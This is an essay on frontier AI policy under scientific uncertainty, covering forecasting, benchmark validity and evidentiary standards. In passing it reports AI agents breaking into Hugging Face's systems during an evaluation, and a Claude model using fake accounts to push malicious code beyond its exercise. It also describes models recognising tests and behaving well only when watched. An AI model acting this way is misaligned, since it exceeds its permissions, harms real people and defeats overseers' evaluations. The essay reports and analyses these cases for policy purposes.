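# Making policy recommendations on frontier AI when the technical facts are unsettled

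## The adviser's problem

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one narrow job. Governments have to decide what rules, if any, these models need, but their advisers disagree about basic facts. Nobody can say with confidence how fast capabilities will grow, and experts don't agree on how well safety tests predict what a model will do once millions of people use it. The adviser's job is to turn this unsettled science into recommendations that a minister or legislature can act on.

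### Who advises, and whom

Some advisers work in government, though until recently very few did. When the chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) arrived in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher. About a year later the institute, which tests models for the government, had more than 30 technical researchers.

Companies advise on the rules that would bind them. OpenAI published proposals for regulating AI in the United States in January 2025, and *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) points out that the company based them on the idea of freedom, mostly freedom from interference. Researchers also advise as a group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states what AI researchers agree needs studying, partly to help governments. It concedes that much of the world has no part in the conversation, including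 an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

Some bodies advise many governments at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the ways of managing those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, where developers built nearly two-thirds of the notable models of 2024. An official of the US Commerce Department did sit on the panel for the 2024 interim edition, though.

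The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving three-year terms. At most two may come from any one country or institution, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report for the Assembly and present it at a meeting of governments and other interested parties.

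### What goes into a recommendation

The recommendation "Governments should license frontier models before release" depends on at least four things. The first is a set of factual claims, such as that dangerous capabilities will arrive soon enough to matter and that officials could spot them before release. The second is a set of value judgements about how much benefit a country should give up to avoid a given harm, and about whose harm counts. The third is the set of options being compared, since a licence can only be better or worse than something else. The fourth is a rule for choosing among those options when the facts are uncertain. Two people who disagree about licensing may disagree about any of these, and evidence bears directly on only some of them.

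The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* told the British government that it might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI safety. Its factual claim was that safety standards and the science of the risks were still immature. For that reason, it noted a debate between two options, creating the regulator soon or leaving it to a later bill, possibly with interim powers for ministers. It also wanted a clear timeline to serve two values, public trust and certainty for developers. But the immaturity of the science does not settle when to create the regulator. One adviser will take it as a reason to wait until there is something solid to write into law, while another will say that a regulator is the body that would make the science mature. The adviser therefore also needs a rule for choosing between the options.

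Advisers often draw up the list of options too quickly. In debates about frontier AI, people tend to turn to legislation before considering other tools. Fourie uses the political scientist Christopher Hood's classification, which divides the tools of government into information, formal authority, money, and the state's own organisation and staff. A government that wants safer models could publish what it knows about them, pass a law, pay for safety research or hire its own testers.

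Values can also shape advice early, sometimes before anyone has proposed a policy. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act listed six problems for the law to solve. By Fourie's count, two were about the dangers of AI, three were about compliance, legal uncertainty and fragmentation, and one was about failing to make the most of the technology, which the Commission framed as a matter of European competitiveness. Fourie does not object to worrying about risk, but argues that an adviser who starts from such a list has few tools for weighing the benefits that would be lost under a rule.

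Facts cannot be completely separated from values, according to Salvaggio (2026) in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, a critique of the UN panel's first report. Salvaggio argues that the panel, in trying to be neutral, adopted a definition of AI that leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. The criticism seems right about definitions, because choosing one is not a finding and it affects what readers notice. Still, Salvaggio also quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so the definition did not keep that fact out of the report. Advisers should be ready to defend their definitions as choices.

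### Unknown odds and conflicting values

Risk is easy to handle when the odds are known. A car insurer does not know which drivers will crash, but it can estimate from years of claims how many will. It can then multiply each possible loss by its probability and set a premium.

Frontier AI mostly presents deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. The standard example is how the technology will develop. The OECD drew up scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to a sharp acceleration. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, stresses that the OECD presents these as plausible futures that cannot be assigned probabilities, and that it found too little evidence to rule any of them out. Bengio (2024), in the interim *International Scientific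 Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, recorded that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

Uncertainty about AI remains deep even when a forecaster puts a number on it, because the people who would have to supply the odds disagree. A car insurer, by contrast, gets its odds from a long record that competitors would read in much the same way. Anyone can still make a forecast, and the 2026 edition draws on forecasts from a research institute that specialises in them.

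Policy disagreements can also come from differences in values. Two ministers can accept the same odds of a serious AI-assisted attack and the same estimate of how much medical research a strict rule would delay, yet want different laws because one minds the attack more and the other minds the delay more. Testing a model won't settle that disagreement, though elections and bargaining might. An adviser can roughly distinguish disagreements about values from disagreements about facts by asking whether the ministers would still disagree if they had the missing measurement. If they would, calling for more research only postpones the argument they need to have.

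### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues put it at the centre of the 2026 report. They warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The risk of acting early would be much smaller if governments could drop a bad rule as soon as its faults showed.

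The evidence comes slowly partly because the science of testing is weak. The report describes a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. Both findings bear on evaluation validity, which is how far a test result supports the conclusions people draw from it.

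Developers also hold information that governments lack. They know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they have in-house systems more capable than anything on sale. Competition pushes them to release quickly. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years.

The UN panel describes the problem a little differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, has it that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. That is only the case against waiting. Someone who read this version alone would conclude that governments should hurry; the two-sided version gives no such answer. (The two bodies are not independent witnesses, incidentally, since Bengio also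 co-chairs the UN panel.)

Advisers knew more about the risk of losing control of AI in autumn 2026 than they had in February, but they still had to make recommendations under uncertainty. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its study of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that a goal the developers had not intended, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present together in a real system. People stopped the agents, so the incident did not meet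 the definition Bengio and colleagues had used. The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might follow. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

### Why the safety report makes no recommendations

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that launched the safety report, ruled out policy and regulatory recommendations. Bengio explained in the interim edition that policymakers must decide how to balance the opportunities against the risks and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Those are value judgements, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority over them. The 2026 edition adds that leaving out recommendations lets governments with different values work from the same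 scientific foundation.

Diplomacy is probably another reason. A report that recommended that governments license frontier models would have trouble keeping the goodwill of more than 30 nominating countries and organisations. Tony Oweke describes the general tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

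A report without recommendations still involves some value judgements. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explain this choice openly and it is defensible, but a legislature that relied on this report alone would learn a lot about cyberattacks and little about copyright. And when a report makes no recommendations, someone else will. At the launch of the UN panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That may be good advice, but it depends on a view about how harmful delay would be, which a non-prescriptive assessment cannot supply on its own.

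### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A legislature can pass no new rule, require developers to test their models and disclose the results, or require a licence before release. It does not know whether dangerous capabilities, such as real help with building a biological weapon, will come slowly or fast, which depends on the capability trajectory (the path and speed of improvement in what AI systems can do). It also does not know whether the available safety tests are sound or poor, so there are four possible futures. The figures are losses, so lower is better. They combine the harm from AI with the costs of the rule itself, on a scale where 0 means neither and 100 is the loss if dangerous capabilities come fast with no rule in place.

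| Option (invented figures) | Slow, sound tests | Slow, poor tests | Fast, sound tests | Fast, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Testing and disclosure | 5 | 5 | 30 | 70 |
| Licence before release | 30 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

With no new rule, the loss in a slow future is zero, because there is no serious harm to prevent and nobody has to comply with anything. In a fast future, the loss is the full 100. As a simplification, test quality makes no difference in this row, because the law doesn't require anyone to run the tests or act on them. But twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, so some voluntary testing would happen anyway, and with sound tests the true loss in a fast future might be well under 100.

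Under a testing-and-disclosure rule, the loss is 5 in either slow future, from staff time, paperwork and perhaps a few weeks' delay. If capabilities advance quickly and the tests are sound, the loss is 30. The tests catch most of the danger and the public learns about it, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a release, so some harm occurs before anyone responds. If the tests are poor instead, the loss rises to 70, because dangerous models pass and their good results reassure people who should be worried. It stays below 100 because disclosure still helps outsiders notice problems the tests missed.

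The licence causes a loss of 30 in both slow futures. Developers wait for permission to release models that would not have done serious harm, users go without them, and smaller firms may give up. Poor tests might well increase the loss by causing mistaken refusals, but the example uses the same figure for both futures for simplicity.

The loss from licensing falls to 20 in the next column, where the danger is real, because some of the models it holds back would have done harm and keeping them off the market is no loss. The 20 reflects the delay to safe models and the occasional mistake. Someone who thinks that fast progress also means large benefits forgone could reasonably write 35 there. If capabilities come fast and the tests are poor, officials approve some dangerous models in good faith. The need for permission still slows releases and gives people time to prepare defences, so the figure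 is 50 rather than 70.

The rows of the table are the options, and the columns are factual claims that nobody can yet confirm. The legislature has no agreed odds for these claims. Each figure combines a forecast with a value judgement, since someone had to decide how many delayed medicines are as bad as one attack. No option has the lowest loss in all four columns, so the legislature needs a rule for choosing between them, which it doesn't yet have.

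## Which technical facts are disputed, and what can be relied on

The columns of the invented table come from two real disputes, over the capability trajectory and evaluation validity. A good deal is settled in both, so an adviser who tells a minister that nobody knows anything leaves out useful information. Quoting a forecast date or a test score without explaining how it was produced claims more than the evidence supports.

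### Forecasts and what goes into them

Most forecasts of AI progress focus on one milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. It synthesises other people's forecasts and adds no new data. Language models drafted most of the text, which the human authors then checked and revised. The review covers three main ways of estimating when AGI might arrive.

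| Method | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) | The wording of the question can move the answer by decades |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) | The platform needs a narrow, checkable definition, which probably makes the dates earlier |
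| Models based on computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | Around 2030 (later analyses with updated data) | Progress outran the assumptions of 2020 |

The dates in different rows refer to slightly different events, and the definition matters even within one survey. The same researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap is reasonable, since employers have to adopt a machine before it replaces anyone, but 69 years seems too long for adoption alone to explain.

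The best-known compute-based model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, starts from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and projects when developers will have comparable resources. Its advantage is that critics can see and change every assumption. Later models add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and their results depend heavily on how much of a researcher's work the modeller thinks AI can take over.

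Forecasts from all three methods have moved towards earlier dates. The methods seem less independent than Sarma and colleagues assume when they say this agreement strengthens the signal. People who forecast on Metaculus can read the surveys and the compute models, and nearly everyone updates when an impressive new system comes out, so the same few events may explain much of all three shifts.

Sarma and colleagues trust some of the inputs to these forecasts more than the dates the forecasts produce. They consider three inputs useful for prediction: trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware; capital investment, which reflects the bets of people who lose money if they are wrong; and scaling laws, which relate the resources spent on training a model to its performance and have held up well in practice. They rate the forecasting methods much lower because too few forecasts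 have reached their target dates to show who is well calibrated, leading benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often saturate within two years, and no independent body has validated the most influential forecasting models.

That ranking looks right, although investors can all be wrong at once, and a company may build data centres mainly because its rivals are. Computing power is also limited as evidence because, as the RAND review acknowledges, the amount of computation used does not determine what a model can do. An adviser can predict with some confidence how much computation developers will be able to buy next year, but can be much less sure how capable the resulting models will be.

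### How past forecasts turned out

Short-term forecasts can be checked against what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts of the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected what company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

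Some forecasts were much too low. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person three hours. Models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

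The worst forecasting miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that when a different expert panel estimated in 2025 the chance of AI solving one by 2040, a quarter of the panel put it at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent.

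Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. First, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, Todd misread benchmark scores. On many tests, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be much closer to a good score than it looks.

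Counting each of these misses as separate evidence would be a mistake, because a single trend may have driven the scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks, and forecasters who misjudged that trend would miss on all of them. Most of the same forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

A second scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), seems to contradict the first. It tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, and by August 2026 only one of the five it had resolved had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would write 90 percent of code by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but the pattern fits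 a distinction that Sarma and colleagues draw between a capability existing, companies deploying it, and society changing as a result. Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly capabilities would advance, while several famous predictions about jobs were premature.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which described a very rapid take-off, is a useful comparison because it made so many checkable claims. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as it had described. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. Progress was slower than in the most aggressive detailed scenario but faster than nearly every panel predicted.

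An adviser who corrects for all this by moving every current forecast earlier risks counting the correction twice. Todd had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, and other forecasters have presumably learned from the same surprises.

### Whether progress is speeding up

The rate at which AI capabilities are improving is disputed, though their current level mostly is not. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at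 the slower rate and about 116 hours at the faster one.

The speed-up since 2024 appears on most measures but not all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined four capability metrics and found that one fitted a straight line, with no acceleration. That metric is based on a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not aimed their recent training at. If that explains the result, the acceleration on other measures came partly from where developers put their effort, and an adviser should hesitate to project it onto abilities that nobody is training for.

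More recent signs of acceleration are harder to interpret. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread with new entries in late 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People have credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research. But each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later.

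The newest data concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers test the model on text it has not seen. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they record the probability *p* that the model gave it based on the preceding text, and they average −log *p* over the whole text. This average is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

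OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that they would help competitors, but argued that developers urgently needed a shared measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss figures use natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent a year.

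That does not mean capabilities are growing seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Loss therefore did not capture most of the progress made in those years.

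There are also doubts about the bend in the loss data. OpenAI admits that the test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This seems a strong explanation, and it can be tested. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone, but if AI is speeding up the research, the fall should continue or steepen. Capability indexes have not shown the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how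 well they use long outputs, an ability that loss does not measure.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International.

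The October report does not contradict the METR analysis, because the two concern different companies and different quantities. OpenAI's pretraining loss can bend while DeepMind's index of finished models follows a straight line. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with his own company's report. He may have had newer models in mind, or both may be true of the same models, if AI assistance kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A series of measurements deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, though DeepMind chose what to release in both cases.

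Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. For an adviser, this means that research may be speeding up at a company whose current models are not yet very dangerous.

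### What a test result supports

The dispute about tests is mostly about how to interpret the results. Two people can accept that a model scored 90 percent and still disagree about what it can do. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, suggests asking exactly what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

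How far a benchmark score can be relied on depends on how broad a claim it is used to support. GPQA, for example, is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which even experts with PhDs score only 65 percent. If a model does very well on it, the claim that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three subjects is mostly sound. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more evidence, since the test doesn't cover medicine or engineering and has no open-ended questions. The claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported.

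The broadest claim is weak on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Testers can measure arithmetic accuracy directly, but they cannot observe "reasoning" or "dangerousness", so they need a stand-in. The stand-in can fail even when the test looks realistic. For example, SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software and accepts a fix if it passes automated checks. METR found in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed.

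Contamination also makes scores too high. If the questions or close copies of them were in the training data, the model may be remembering answers. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this across widely used tests. They favour benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that generate questions on the spot, and private question sets under strict access controls. An official can ask whether the developer could have seen the test before training the model.

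Scores can also be too low because of under-elicitation, which means that testers fail to draw out what a model can do, perhaps because they gave it a clumsy prompt, too few attempts or no tools. Sometimes a little extra training changes the result. METR's researchers measured how well four models could control their own written reasoning when told to, which matters because people monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. The average score was 2.9 percent. After fine-tuning on a small set of examples, it rose to 8.8 percent on tasks unlike those in the examples. That is still low, but it is about three times the first score, which was therefore not a limit on what the models could do.

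Some models can recognise tests. METR's *Notes* also describe a study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like bait.

Test results can be hard to interpret, as an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute shows. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious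 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either cause would produce the better behaviour, so more results of the same kind cannot settle the disagreement, though a test that the models could not distinguish from ordinary use might.

### Passing, failing and the burden of proof

When a model passes a capability test, it has shown that it can do the task in at least one setup, though contamination or a faulty scoring rule can undermine that conclusion. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model cannot do the task, because no tester has time to rule out every prompt, tool, budget and bit of extra training that might make it succeed. Testers can make a failure more informative by trying harder to get the model to succeed. An official can learn much more from a skilled, well-resourced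 team's failure after a month of trying than from a single afternoon of testing with the default settings, but even the month-long effort reveals little about what somebody will manage next year with better tools.

In tests of behaviour, by contrast, one clear case of misconduct proves that a model can misbehave, but finding none proves little. Suppose the institute had seen no misconduct in its 43 runs. At 95 percent confidence, that result would still have been compatible with a true rate of nearly 7 percent, because a model that misbehaves in 7 percent of runs has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 43 without misconduct. That rate would be intolerable in a model used millions of times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model acts in the test as it would outside, and test recognition puts that assumption in doubt.

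The word "passed" can mislead readers of a briefing. It can mean that a model showed a dangerous ability in a test, such as being able to help build a weapon, or only that a safety test didn't find a problem.

### One model with two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments. It scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and was the first model to do so. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. When the test came out in March, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent.

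The two scores support different claims. The perfect score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can master this test under favourable conditions. It does not support the claim that a customer who connects the model to ordinary software will see flawless results, and 70.3 percent is probably the better guide to what that customer will see. Neither score is enough to show that the model reasons as well as a person, for the same reason that GPQA is not enough.

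Comparisons between companies need even more care. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra when both models take the test in the same way. OpenAI's score of 100 percent is higher but comes from a different setup, so comparing it with Fable's 79 doesn't reliably show which model is better.

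If the test had measured a dangerous ability, a regulator who saw only the standard result might have concluded that nearly a third of the test was beyond the model, when a change of setup was enough to show that it was not. A rule based on the lower figure would have been out of date before it came into force, even if no one had trained a new model. Safety planning should usually use the higher figure, since people who want to misuse a model will look for the best setup. The standard figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, though a trial in the hospital would be better than either figure.

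### A company's claim that risk is low

The three questions also work on arguments much longer than a test score. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the 186-page document, notes that the previous report put the risk at "very low".

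The claim is about catastrophic harm from the models that existed in the summer of 2026. Nobody could test that directly, so Anthropic combined several smaller claims: models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, experience with earlier models makes severe misalignment unlikely, its alignment tests found none, and monitoring would probably catch much of what the tests missed. The company lists ways this argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

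METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

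The evidence roughly supports the claim for the models of that summer. The reviewers relied mostly on what the models could not yet do, but a minister who hears that "an independent reviewer agreed that the risk is low" will probably think somebody checked the safeguards and found them good. Reassurance based on inability gets weaker with each more capable model, and inability is the hardest thing for a test to establish.

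Jurkovic and colleagues call their own review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked their work. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders publish such criticism, but the arrangement is well short of an audit. METR had much better access for its November review of the section on automated research, so an adviser who cites "METR's review" should say which one.

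### What an adviser can assert

Each kind of evidence supports some sentences in a briefing and not others that sound similar.

| Evidence | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and investment | Developers will probably have far more computing power next year | Models will reach a given ability by a given date |
| Surveys and forecasting platforms | Informed people disagree by decades, and their estimates have moved earlier | Experts expect AGI in 2047 |
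| Forecasting record since early 2025 | Most forecasters underestimated progress on measurable tasks | Forecasts about jobs and growth are also too slow |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's base models have improved unusually fast since early 2026 | AI is now improving itself seven times faster |
| Success on a capability test | The model can do this task in this setup | The model has the general ability the test is named after |
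| Failure on a capability test | These testers did not get the model to do it with these resources | The model cannot do it |
| Clean result on a safety test | The testers saw no misconduct under these conditions | The model is safe |
| Company risk report with outside review | The reviewers agreed, for these models and these reasons | Independent experts have verified the safeguards |

These sentences also change how to read the invented example, which treats the quality of testing as a single fact, "sound tests" or "poor tests", that the legislature might learn. Real tests are fairly sound when they detect a dangerous ability but fairly poor when they find nothing. A legislature that saw many alarming results could act on them with some confidence. If it saw only reassuring results, it would not know whether it was in a column with sound tests or one with poor tests. In the fast futures,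 the invented loss from a testing-and-disclosure rule is 30 if the tests are sound and 70 if they are poor.

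## How much evidence should be needed before acting

A legislature that cannot tell whether its tests are sound still has to decide whether to act on the results. Many advisers recommend waiting for better evidence, and they call this evidence-based AI policy. The name makes the position hard to oppose, since both sides want policy to be based on evidence. They disagree about how strong the evidence should be before a government imposes a rule, and what the government should do in the meantime.

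### The case for a high bar

In 2024, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect this and similar calls from investors and politicians in order to argue against them. The argument for the high bar has four premises, though its supporters rarely state the last one:

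1. Some rules for AI are costly and hard to undo.
2. The worst harms they are meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody has good data on how likely those harms are.
3. Unless a government knows the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines, it cannot tell whether a rule addresses a real problem.
4. Waiting for better evidence will not itself do serious damage.

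If all four are true, governments should hold off on costly rules until the evidence is strong.

Few people dispute that some rules are costly and hard to undo. Data is also lacking, but more for some harms than others. The evidence on AI-assisted scams, sexual images made without consent and breaches of privacy is already solid, while the evidence on biological attacks and loss of control is partial. Considering marginal risk can also lead to a better remedy. If a terrorist has to buy biological materials regardless of what a chatbot explains, checks on the sellers reduce the danger with or without AI.

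The argument for a high bar of evidence is weak where it assumes that waiting is safe. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that direct evidence of a catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself, which we hope never to see. Supporters of a high bar can answer that indirect evidence would be enough, such as a test in which a model gives an amateur real help with a weapon. But then they need to say in advance which results would be enough, because someone who can't name any finding that would justify a rule opposes the rule regardless of the evidence.

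What counts as evidence is also partly a choice. Health officials mostly want randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials routinely act on theory and forecasts. Quite a lot of what people say about next year's models is evidence by the economic standard, but almost none of it is by the health standard.

In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others set out a fuller position, which called for more government action than the slogan suggests. On this view, a government that lacks evidence has a duty to seek it. The group wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make major developers tell the public more about their safety practices, and track harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, since most companies' terms of service forbid it.

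### The case against a high bar

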